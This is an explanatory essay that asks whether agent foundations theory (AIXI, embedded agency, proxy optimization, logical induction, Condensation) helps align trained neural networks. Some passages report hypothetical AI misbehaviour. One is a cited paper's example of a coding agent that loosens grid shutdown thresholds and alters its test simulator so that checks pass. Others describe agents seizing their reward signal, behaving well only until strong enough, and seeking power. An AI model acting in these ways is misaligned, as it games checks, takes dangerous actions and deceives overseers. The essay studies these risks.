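# Whether the Theory of Ideal Agents Helps to Align Deep Learning Systems

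## Theories of ideal agents and how neural networks are trained

Agent foundations research seeks a general theory of how agents reason, choose, model themselves and trust their successors. It is meant to help with AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Much of this work concerns ideal agents, which are mathematical models of a reasoner that chooses optimally, often with unlimited computing power. But engineers build today's leading AI systems by training large neural networks on data, rather than deriving them from axioms of rational choice. Researchers therefore disagree about whether a theory of ideal agents helps to make trained networks safe.

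The name comes from a research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has since changed course. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify goals worth pursuing, and how to ensure the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their mistakes. Most of the agenda's open problems concerned the first question, which they called highly reliable agent design. They argued that where mistakes can kill people, certain theoretical insights have to come before the engineering, though they did not claim to know whether smarter-than-human machines were ten years away or a hundred.

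### Expected utility

The standard ideal agent is the expected utility maximizer. It picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average of a fixed numerical value placed on outcomes, and that value is the outcome's utility. In symbols, the expected utility of an act $A$ is

$$EU(A)=\sum_{o\in O}P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $O$ is the set of possible outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of $o$.

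The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. The possible outcomes are staying dry with free hands (utility 10), staying dry but carrying the umbrella (5), and getting wet (0). Taking the umbrella has a utility of 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order of preference is the same, but taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Applying expected utility theory therefore requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, not just how the outcomes rank.

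Expected utility theory sets no limit on what an agent may want, so a selfless agent can maximize expected utility as well as a greedy one. The theory is accepted as a model of rationality largely because of coherence theorems, which show that choices that violate certain axioms cannot count as maximizing expected utility, or that they leave the agent open to exploitation. But the formula can be applied only after someone has supplied the list of acts, the outcomes and the probabilities.

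### AIXI and what it assumes

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist now at Google DeepMind, proposed a way to fill in the probabilities. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* Hutter starts from the observation that one can state any task requiring intelligence as the maximization of some expected utility, so that the main thing missing is a prior, the probabilities an agent holds before it has seen anything. The result is AIXI, the best-known complete model of an ideal agent. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world, gives simpler ones more weight, and drops those that its observations contradict. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. In the form that Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give it, the action at step $k$ is

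$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that could be generating the world, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the program's weight. $U$ is a universal computer that runs the program, not a utility function, and the condition under the last sum keeps only programs whose output matches the observations $o$ and rewards $r$. The bracket adds up reward from now until the final step $m$. The alternating maxima and sums represent planning, in which the agent chooses the best action, averages over the observations and rewards that might follow, and chooses again.

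AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent earns more expected reward averaged over all computable environments with those simplicity weights, though another agent may do better in any single environment (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, *From AGI to ASI*, 2026). The choice of weights can matter a great deal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) discusses a "dogmatic" prior under which the agent starts out nearly certain that departing from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. Such an agent may never try anything else, and so may never learn that it was wrong.

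AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can run it. Hutter granted in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that it is more a formal definition than an algorithm. Some programs approximate it, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing computing power to keep improving steadily.

AIXI's most obvious idealization is unlimited computation. It also assumes a clean border between agent and world. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic" and compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold every possible game in mind. The player never has to consider being part of the game. A real robot or computer program is part of the world it is trying to change, is far smaller than that world, and is made of the same material.

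Ideal reasoners also know all the logical consequences of what they believe. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine, a complicated contraption that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Standard probability theory allows a reasoner to be unsure which machine is in the box, but it assumes that a reasoner who knows the machine also knows which chute the ball will fall into. Real reasoners can have the full blueprint and still not know which chute it will be, because working it out takes too long.

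These gaps matter for safety as well as realism. An agent that maximizes a reward signal has a reason to seize control of that signal, and Soares and Fallenstein expected agents that score well by AIXI's standard to do so. A complete theory of intelligence in Hutter's sense could therefore leave alignment unsolved.

### Embedded agency

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, smaller than it, and made of parts that may conflict. Demski and Garrabrant divide it into four problem areas, which they regard as sides of a single problem:

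- Decision theory is the study of how an agent should compare possible actions when its own choice is one more fact about the world it is reasoning about.
- Embedded world-models are models of the world that fit inside an agent much smaller than that world.
- Robust delegation is the problem of building a successor more intelligent than its maker that will still serve the maker's goals.
- Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's own parts from working against one another or against the whole.

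Most of this rearranges the 2014 agenda, though subsystem alignment was new. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) placed reasoning under logical uncertainty in embedded world-models, and learning human values and tolerating programmers' errors in robust delegation.

The five-and-ten problem is a simple example. An agent that cares only about money can take a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill. Suppose it knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the \$10. The probability that it takes the \$5 is then zero, so the expected utility of taking the \$5, computed in the usual way by conditioning on that action, is 0/0, which is undefined.

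An agent that reasons by proof can take \$5 when it could have taken \$10. Suppose the agent searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the 5 I get $x$, and if I take the 10 I get $y$", and takes the 5 if it finds one with $x$ greater than $y$. If the sentence with $x=5$ and $y=0$ had a proof, the agent would find it and take the 5. The first half of the sentence would then be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. So if the sentence is provable, it is true. This implication can itself be proved, and by a result called Löb's theorem, any sentence for which it can be proved is provable. Given enough time to search, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the \$5. No engineer would build such a program to pick up money, but the example matters because the agent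 makes no logical error and more thinking would not correct its choice.

Genewein and colleagues credit *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* with extending AIXI to agents that are part of their environment and share it with other agents of the same kind, but they still consider the gap between this mathematics and deep learning an open problem.

### How developers make a trained network

A neural network is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers write the function's general form, and an automatic procedure sets the numbers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such models learn to do tasks from data instead of following hand-written instructions, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes.

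The first stage is pretraining. Engineers feed the network text, and for each position it outputs a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The algorithm then changes the parameters $\theta$ to reduce a loss:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_t\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

The true next token adds about 0.7 to the loss if the network gave it a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred. Large language models are trained on trillions of tokens. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese language model, gives the model's size as 744 billion parameters and its training data as 28.5 trillion tokens. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts that model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens.

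Pretraining produces a model that continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want and on human feedback. In a common method of using human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a separate network learns to predict which one they will prefer, and its predictions become the reward for further training. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 documentation for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it employs crowd workers to select preferred answers. It aims all training after pretraining at the values in a written constitution.

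Developers then use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and code, and increasingly on long tasks. *Environments as Scaffold* (2026) lists tool use, web navigation and code execution among these long tasks, and notes that developers usually train the model on worked examples first. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the algorithm makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. GLM-5's developers first trained it on long records of agent work, increasing the amount of text it can handle at once from about 4,000 tokens to 200,000. They then used reinforcement learning on reasoning, followed by agent tasks and then general tasks.

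What the algorithm tries to increase at this stage is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is one whole attempt and $R(\tau)$ its score. This has the same shape as expected utility, with reward in the place of utility, and the resemblance is easy to over-read. The thing that climbs $J$ is the training algorithm, and it does so by changing parameters. A network that represents the reward and plans to obtain it could score well, and so could a network with a large stock of good habits. The formula does not distinguish between them.

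Finally, developers run the trained model as a language-model agent. Software gives the model memory, a browser, a command line and other tools, and feeds the results of each action back to it in a loop until the task is done. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a recent model, the model can run loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents.

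Developers choose the architecture, the data, the loss, the reward and the tools, but they do not write the reasoning that results. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that models learn their own strategies, which "arrive inscrutable to us". Anthropic's interpretability team now has methods that turn some of a model's internal states into readable text. Reading a strategy after training is still different from specifying it beforehand. AIXI's definition does specify the prior, the planning and the goal, but no machine runs it.

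The theory of ideal agents is most closely connected to neural network training through the problem of subsystem alignment. Demski and Garrabrant warn that any search through a space rich enough to contain agents may find something that is itself an optimizer, perhaps with a goal other than the searcher's. Training is a search of this kind through the space of parameters. The theory alone cannot settle whether training does find such optimizers, because that is a question about networks.

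### Three meanings of "relevant"

Arguments about whether agent foundations is relevant to deep learning often run together three claims that call for different evidence.

One possible link is that the theory describes today's networks. On this view, a language-model agent already chooses roughly as if it had a utility function and beliefs, and an observer who knew these could predict what it will do. Experiments on existing models can test this. Genewein and colleagues suggest a looser link, in which pretraining is a resource-bounded approximation to the ideal predictor inside AIXI. They consider it an open question whether reinforcement learning then teaches models to make decisions in anything like the way AIXI does.

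A separate claim is that the theory will describe systems much more capable than today's, even if it fits current ones badly. Genewein and colleagues lean toward this view. They hold that the theory of the limit becomes more relevant as systems grow stronger, but add that practical superintelligence may arrive before anyone has connected theory to practice. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, a machine learning position paper, supports the claim without relying on AIXI. It argues that a human-level system trained like current models could learn internal goals that carry over to new situations, and could pursue them by seeking power. Such a system would be an agent in a worrying sense, but it would not necessarily maximize the expectation of one fixed utility function, which is a much stronger property. Nobody can yet run the decisive experiment, so the claim about more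 capable systems rests on theorems, trends and extrapolation, and an incoherent chatbot in 2026 is weak evidence against it.

The remaining claim is that the theory helps even if no present or future network behaves like an ideal agent. Thermodynamics, for example, limits how efficient an engine can be without specifying how to build one. Soares and Fallenstein sought something similar when they distinguished knowing exactly what problem a system should solve from knowing why a particular system solves it. They wrote that the second kind of knowledge must wait until the systems exist, and their agenda was about the first. On this reading, the theory may produce only clearer concepts, which MIRI later called deconfusion. A poor fit between networks and ideal agents would then not count against the theory, but it would be a serious objection if, after years of work, the people who train and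 test networks had found nothing in it that they could use.

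## The argument that agency must be understood before AI can be aligned

Some agent foundations researchers claim more than relevance. They hold that nobody will be able to align very capable AI without first understanding agency, meaning what it is for a system to have goals, model the world and act on it. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to write down the argument behind MIRI's work on highly reliable agent design (HRAD). Open Philanthropy staff spent more than a hundred hours on detailed versions, none of which seemed to capture MIRI's views well, and Dewey fell back on a simple one:

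1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and with many plausible systems people will be unable to intervene once the system is capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Designers who lack such a description are therefore likely to cause a catastrophe, so understanding has to come first.

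### Small mistakes and large targets

Nate Soares of MIRI replied in the comments that this was a decent summary, but rewrote the premise about minor mistakes. In Soares's version, designers can make many early mistakes that look small but leave the finished system extremely difficult to align. Soares compared them to the early 1970s decision to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. Programmers were still dealing with the resulting security holes decades later.

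Soares did not think the code of an advanced AI had to be free of bugs. He thought a serious flaw would most likely either stop the system from working or misalign it in a way its developers could easily see. He considered one of the most likely failures to be a team knowing its system is misaligned but being unable to work out how to fix it in a reasonable time.

In Dewey's wording, a small mistake leads to catastrophe. In Soares's, it leaves a team stuck with a system it knows is unsafe, and catastrophe follows only if that team or a competitor runs such a system anyway. The case for theory then depends partly on how much time and restraint developers have, which no theory of agents can determine.

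The premise about intervention also needs further support, because a point of no return is most worrying if serious failures stay hidden until then. Dewey expected weaker systems to show at least some failures that researchers could learn from, but granted that an AI would give no such warning if it behaved well only until it was strong enough to do otherwise.

Dewey had more doubts about whether designers need a complete description of good reasoning, and had found no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone repair or design a real one. A rival approach was to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Drawing on the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Dewey argued that such a system does not need a perfect model of human wishes. Even a vague model would include the fact that people do not want to be killed, and a system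 that starts roughly right will ask when it is unsure, so small errors do not matter much. Dewey put the chance that mature HRAD work would significantly help at around 10%.

Dewey agreed with MIRI that people should be very worried if they cannot describe an advanced system in a way that makes them confident it is aligned. But the premises do not require this description to come from any particular source, and it could come from studying trained networks.

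### Four ways the theory might help

*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) distinguishes four arguments for the research. Supporters and critics had often conflated them.

| Case | Claim | What has to be true | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | The research has some value for safety, though perhaps less than other work | It clarifies at least one real safety problem | It might speed up AI capabilities too |
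| Deconfusion | Alignment is hopeless while researchers lack clear concepts of agency | Even an imprecise theory helps people to align AI | An imprecise theory is too remote from real systems |
| Precise specification | A theory can be exact enough to build an agent from the ground up | Such a theory exists and builders can use it | Good reasoning may be messy, or the theory too costly to apply |
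| Prediction | A theory can be exact enough to predict any agent, however it came about | A general theory of all agents exists | The same doubts, about a more demanding theory |

Rice and Manheim explain the difference between precise specification and prediction with two symbols from logic. Let $P(x)$ stand for "we can understand and predict, in a satisfying way, how the AI system $x$ will act". Precise specification requires a theory under which

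$$\exists x\,P(x)$$

meaning that there exists at least one advanced system that we understand. Prediction requires a theory under which

$$\forall x\,P(x)$$

meaning that we understand every such system, including those whose builders do not know how they work inside.

A theory that yields one well-understood design could be correct without applying to networks trained in the usual way. It would make the world safer only if developers adopted the design. A "for all" theory would cover trained networks directly. So evidence that networks do not fit the theory of ideal agents greatly weakens the prediction case but has little bearing on the case for precise specification.

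Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who made the prediction case, though some critics seemed to attribute it to MIRI. They found one researcher outside MIRI, John Wentworth, who was working towards it and thought it was enough to make HRAD the top priority. Someone who replied to Rice's 2020 blog post *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, on which the paper builds, doubted that anyone could have such a theory while human-level AI was still a new technology.

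Deconfusion requires less precision, but an objection from the alignment researcher Rohin Shah still applies to it. Using HRAD takes two steps, because researchers have to apply the theory to machine learning and then use machine learning to build a safe advanced system. Shah thinks an imprecise theory can support one step but not two. Physics supports long chains of inference because its errors stay small and measurable, whereas a rough analogy quickly becomes unreliable. The objection is weaker if the concepts help people directly, for example if an engineer can use them to decide what to test for.

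All the cases except incidental utility also assume that research on making machine learning safe is unlikely to succeed by itself. One commenter on Rice's post thought this framing too strict, and suggested listing the research that the mainstream field will finish anyway before human-level AI arrives, then looking for the smallest addition that would make alignment possible. HRAD could be the most valuable part of that addition even if it is only one of several things alignment requires.

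### The argument from proxies

In reply to Dewey, Soares mentioned a failure that MIRI thought it could foresee: a system's objective may track the intended one while the system is weak and diverge from it as the system gets stronger. Wentworth built a full argument on this in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). It begins with a deliberately simple plan, in which people label outcomes as good or bad and engineers train an AI to produce the good ones. The plan allows two errors that are tolerable until a system optimizes hard: the labels will sometimes reward things that only look good, and the trained system may learn a goal that agrees with the labels in training but departs from them elsewhere.

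Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Wentworth illustrates it with a story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the number of nails, the factory made tiny, useless ones, and when they rewarded weight, it made nails like lumps of steel.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), gives a small numerical case. Suppose the value of the world is $x+y$, where $x$ is happiness and $y$ is beauty. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources impose the constraint $2^x+2^y\le 20$. Planners can measure only happiness, so they maximize $x$. They start at $x=3$, $y=3$, use up the spare resources, and then take resources away from beauty:

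| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises at every step. True value first rises close to the best possible total of 6.64, then falls to well below where it started, so anyone who tested the policy only in its early stages would have approved of it.

Whether maximizing happiness does harm depends on the starting point, however. From $x=2$, $y=2$, where the true value is 4, it leads to the same final state, which is now an improvement. Neth therefore looks for the conditions under which proxies do harm. One sufficient condition is that some unmeasured feature is above its minimum today and every state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. Neth finds it plausible that the real world meets this condition, but the result concerns the long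 run and does not establish how soon the harm begins.

Wentworth's remedy is to find the exact concept. Suppose engineers want to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio, and they ensure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. An adversary may still recover information. For example, if a secret number is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, its square has zero correlation with it but reveals whether the number is 0. If the engineers instead ensure zero mutual information, which counts every kind of statistical dependence, the adversary can learn nothing about the secrets from the leak. Wentworth calls a definition that holds up under this sort of pressure a "True Name".

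Alignment might need such a definition of human values, or of something that reliably points to them. It might also need definitions of "optimizer" and "goal", so that researchers could inspect a trained network for goals nobody intended. In this argument, the need for these definitions connects labelling outcomes to the theory of agency.

The argument gives good reason to distrust a fixed, approximate target under strong optimization, but less reason to think that the exact concept exists. Information leakage turned out to have a neat definition, but human values may not, and Wentworth asks for a definition of them only "insofar as such a thing exists". The existing theory of rational choice does not supply the exact concept either, since, as Neth points out, an AI could obey all the axioms of expected utility theory and still kill everyone.

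There is also another way to respond to bad proxies, which is to optimize less. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a very capable agent that maximizes a fixed proxy $\hat r$ for its designer's true preferences $r^*$ over outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, the agent can stay above a safety threshold only if

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ge\frac{D}{p}$$

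The left side is the number of bits the proxy carries about the true preferences. On the right, $D$ grows with the number of bits it takes to identify one safe outcome, and $p$ is the agent's best average chance of bringing about any single outcome it aims for. In a complicated world $p$ is tiny, so the designer would have to supply a prohibitive amount of information. The paper's example is a coding agent that runs a power grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated tests. The agent loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, which risks a catastrophic blackout.

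Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe. Marklund and colleagues also prove that even a proxy with very little information can improve on the starting point if the designer limits the optimization enough. But a limited agent achieves less, so developers will be tempted to loosen the limit.

The theorem does not rule out Wentworth's remedy. It assumes that the values of different outcomes, or of clusters of similar outcomes, are statistically independent. A compact formula for human values would violate that assumption, because knowing the value of some outcomes would reveal the value of others. The theorem also applies only to a proxy that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment, and Marklund and colleagues suggest continual learning of preferences as a possible solution.

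*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that developers cannot robustly implement an intended goal in an AI system, however well they specify it, and proposes limiting general-purpose optimization instead. If that is right, exact concepts would not be enough for alignment, even if they let developers define human values perfectly.

### One predictable design or a theory of minds

*Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* (2026) announces a group at Resolution, an organization working on automated alignment research. In it, Jeremy Gillen argues that engineers in most fields can reason precisely about situations nobody has yet seen and base design decisions on the results, but that AI researchers cannot. He says a theory of minds would let researchers ask exact questions about what a superintelligent system will do after it has learned a great deal, modified itself and dealt with other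 agents. He adds that the work is unlikely to be very useful if such systems arrive soon.

It is reasonable to want precise reasoning about new situations, which good behaviour in tests does not provide, but this may not require a general theory of agency. An engineer can predict how one bridge will behave without a theory of every structure that could stand up. *We are confused about agency*, an early 2026 post from within the field, makes a similar objection. Its title is a slogan that agent foundations researchers often use to argue for delaying AI, and the post gives about 65% confidence that the slogan is wrong. Statistics, economics, game theory and other fields already share powerful concepts for describing agents. Agency may simply be intricate, as life is, with some general principles and many different mechanisms.

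The author prefers to name specific confusions one at a time, such as what it would mean for a powerful learning system to have knowledge that people can read, or what it takes for one system to reliably let another correct it. In the comments, the author adds that designing one thing that works predictably is often easier than checking whether an arbitrary thing works. For example, programmers can write programs they can verify, but they cannot verify every program they are given. In Rice and Manheim's terms, the slogan leads researchers to look for a "for all" result when safety needs a "there exists" result.

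One critic conceded that a builder need not understand most minds, but thought nobody could design a safe one without understanding minds somewhat more generally. A powerful AI may rewrite itself, so its designer has to know which of its features will last. A readable memory or a willingness to accept correction helps little if the system later removes it. This is a good reason not to study each safety property in complete isolation, though the critic could not say how much general understanding is enough.

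Another commenter defended the slogan on different grounds, arguing that researchers do have a theory, expected utility maximization, but that its anomalies suggest a much better one can be found. Physicists before Einstein had many successful equations involving space and time, but they would have been wrong to conclude that they understood either. The commenter concluded that researchers should pursue the clearest anomalies, even those with no obvious link to safety.

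One such anomaly is the agent that reasons its way to the \$5 bill. Wentworth described another in episode 15 of AXRP (2022), a podcast on AI safety research. Coherence theorems appear to imply that any system from which traders cannot extract free money is an expected utility maximizer. Traders cannot extract free money from an ideal financial market, so it should have a utility function. But economists have shown that in general it has none, because there may be no single "representative agent" whose choices match those of the market as a whole.

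The post's author replied that expected utility works well for ideal agents, but that there is no prior reason to expect an equally clean theory of agents with limited computing power. Different models might suit different aspects of such agents. Another commenter argued that a good theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the limits are removed, much as newer physics recovers older physics as a special case. The author answered that this describes what a clean theory would look like but does not show that one exists.

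The author is right on that point. The anomalies show that expected utility theory is incomplete, but a set of separate models could explain them just as well as a single deeper theory could. The disagreement depends on whether a precise theory of limited reasoners exists. Rice and Manheim's precise specification case also requires such a theory. Even if one exists, its supporters would still have to show that it answers the questions about readable knowledge and correction sooner than direct work would.

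## Deconfusion as a research method

To find a precise theory of limited reasoners, agent foundations researchers mostly use a method that MIRI calls deconfusion. In a 2018 account of MIRI's research, Nate Soares defined it as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares's example is infinity. A ten-year-old, or one of the best mathematicians of 1700, might ask how 8 plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides, which seems to show that 8 equals 0. Soares no longer had this trouble by age 20, despite being a lesser mathematician than the best of 1700, because Georg Cantor and others had worked out clearer concepts that any student can learn.

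Cantor counted two collections as the same size if one can pair off their members with none left over. Adding eight items to an endless list then leaves its size unchanged, because every old item can move eight places down to make room. Taking infinitely many items off an endless list may leave none, eight or infinitely many, so subtraction has no single answer and the step that led to 8 = 0 is not allowed. Under this definition there are also as many even numbers as whole numbers, so mathematicians had to give up the intuition that a whole is always larger than its parts.

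Deconfusion research tends to follow the same course:

1. Start from a concept that leads to contradictions or circular talk.
2. Build a toy case in which the current formal models break.
3. Propose a definition.
4. Prove what follows from it.
5. Compare the results with intuition.
6. Revise the definition or give up the intuition.

Soares's own example of a confused concept in AI is "reasoning about the real world". Nobody needs to fear that a chess program will take over the world, partly because it reasons only about a board. Some dangers seem to begin when a system reasons about reality, but it is hard to say what that means. Reasoning about reality cannot require an accurate physical theory, since ancient humans did it well without one. It might require an internal model of the whole world, but then one must explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as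 such a model and a chessboard does not. Soares had no answer. The aim of studying such questions was to give future developers a clear view of the problem, much as Maxwell's equations made Faraday's intuitions about electromagnetism available to everyone. Soares did not expect the answers to tell engineers directly how to build a safe system.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) took this approach in *Logical Induction*, asking how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Mathematicians do this informally all the time. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, the five MIRI researchers were tempted to become more confident that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, but they had no principled way to decide how much more.

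Standard probability theory fails in a simple case. Let $\phi$ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The laws of probability require that if $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ is at least as probable as $A$. If $\phi$ is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of $\phi$ as of 1 + 1 = 2. But someone who has not computed the digit should presumably assign $\phi$ a probability of about 10%.

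The usual defence of these laws is that a bookmaker could take unlimited money from anyone who broke them. But a bookmaker can also exploit anyone who is missing even one logical fact, so complete immunity requires logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues required their reasoner to be safe only from bookmakers with limited computing power.

"Logical Induction" describes the reasoner as a market. On each day $n$, the reasoner sets a price between \$0 and \$1 for a share in each sentence. The share pays \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. A slow deductive process publishes theorems. By day $n$ it might have published everything with a proof of at most $n$ characters. Traders buy and sell based on the day and the history of prices. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to work out its strategy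 for day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

Suppose that a share of $\phi$ costs 40 cents and a share of another sentence, $\psi$, costs 30 cents. A trader who buys three shares of $\phi$ and sells two of $\psi$ pays a net 60 cents. If $\phi$ is true and $\psi$ is false, the trader gains \$2.40, and in the reverse case the trader loses \$2.60. Once the deductive process publishes a proof of $\phi$, the cases in which $\phi$ is false are ruled out, and the trader is certain to gain at least 40 cents.

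A trader exploits the market if the set of values

$$\Big\{\,W\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big)\;:\;n\ge 1,\;W\in PC(D_n)\Big\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. Here $T_i$ is the trade on day $i$, and $D_n$ is the set of theorems published by day $n$. Each $W$ in $PC(D_n)$ is a way of labelling sentences true or false that elementary logic cannot yet rule out, given those theorems. The expression $W(\ldots)$ is what the trader's accumulated cash and shares would be worth if that labelling were correct. An exploiting trader thus risks a bounded amount while its possible winnings grow forever. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, and a reasoner that meets it is a logical inductor.

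We can derive a piece of logic from this criterion with a very simple trader. The sentences "$\phi$" and "not not $\phi$" always have the same truth value. Suppose that every day the trader buys $d$ shares of the cheaper sentence and sells $d$ shares of the more expensive one, where $d$ is the difference between their prices. The payouts cancel out, and the trader keeps $d^2$. A gap of 10 cents therefore yields one cent a day without risk. If the gap lasted forever, the profit would have no limit, so a logical inductor's prices for the two sentences must converge. Traders who bet on frequencies have a similar effect on the prices of claims about the digits of π. If no efficient method can predict the later digits, the price of "the $n$th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

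Sentences about the market itself need more care. Suppose a sentence is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. Traders would profit by buying it at any price below 50 cents and by selling it at any other price. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the paradox by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. They use the same fact to construct a logical inductor. Their algorithm goes through a list of all efficient traders, merges more of them into a single "supertrader" each day, and finds prices at which the supertrader has nothing to gain.

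To compare the definition with intuition, the paper lists 17 properties that philosophers and computer scientists have wanted from a good reasoner about logic. The algorithm was built to satisfy two: a computer can run it, and efficient traders cannot exploit it. Ten others follow, including good calibration, avoiding certainty without proof, and trusting one's future beliefs more than one's present ones. That so much follows from one criterion is the main reason to think it captures something real about reasoning. A reasoner that sees more and more examples of a true general claim should arguably also approach certainty about it, but no computable method can do this and also be logically consistent in the limit, so this intuition has to be given up.

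The logical induction algorithm is impractical. It wastes computing power, and its good properties hold only in the limit or after a delay that may be enormous. It also cannot decide which questions are worth thinking about, which matters a great deal to a reasoner with limited time. Soares called logical induction "at least a clue" about why people use words like "probably" in mathematics, and not a full account. Logical induction does show that a clean theory can exist for reasoners that are not logically omniscient. But the computing limits in its definition apply to the traders, and the reasoner must guard against more of them every day. A trained network has a fixed amount of computation for each answer, and the theory offers little guidance on how to use it.

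### Condensation

Some current work applies the same method to concepts. Two models of the world can make identical predictions while using quite different internal structures, a problem that *Natural Latents* (2025) traces to the philosopher W. V. Quine. If an AI's concepts had no counterparts among human ones, people could not read its goals or reliably state their own to it. Yet babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. This suggests that different minds often arrive at the same concepts, and a theory should explain when this happens.

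Sam Eisenstat proposed such a theory, Condensation, in 2025. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains it with the example of an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions from a known list, and clerks answer from notebooks, each tagged with the questions it bears on. The clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions, and a filing system scores better the less text the clerk has to fetch. Ordinary data compression makes the whole archive as short as possible, but often turns it into an unreadable blob. Under Condensation, a filing system scores better if it puts shared information in a notebook of its own, with the right tags.

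Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, works through a small example. A coin toss selects a topic, animals or tools. Three words then follow, each either "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and either "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. One bit of information identifies the topic, and one more bit per word identifies the word. The number of bits a clerk has to read depends on where the topic is filed:

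| Filing system | Question about word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | All three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word separately, with no shared topic | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic tagged with words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Topic tagged with all three words | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The last system reaches the theoretical minimum for every question. The others make the clerk read the topic more than once.

Eisenstat proved that any two systems that come close enough to the minimum on every question must contain nearly the same information under the same tags, counting the notebooks with broader tags as well. Two minds that organize the same data well enough could then translate between their concepts. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) explains when a perfect system exists. One condition is that any single observation must reveal every shared concept that bears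 on it. The word "cat", for instance, reveals that the topic is animals. But in the paper's example of clustered points, a single point gives only a rough idea of where its cluster is centred, so the match is imperfect.

Demski lists further limits. Some data cannot be condensed well, and the theory doesn't account for the computation needed to answer a question once the clerk has the notebooks. It also assumes that visitors ask several questions at once, which is hard to justify except by the results the assumption makes possible.

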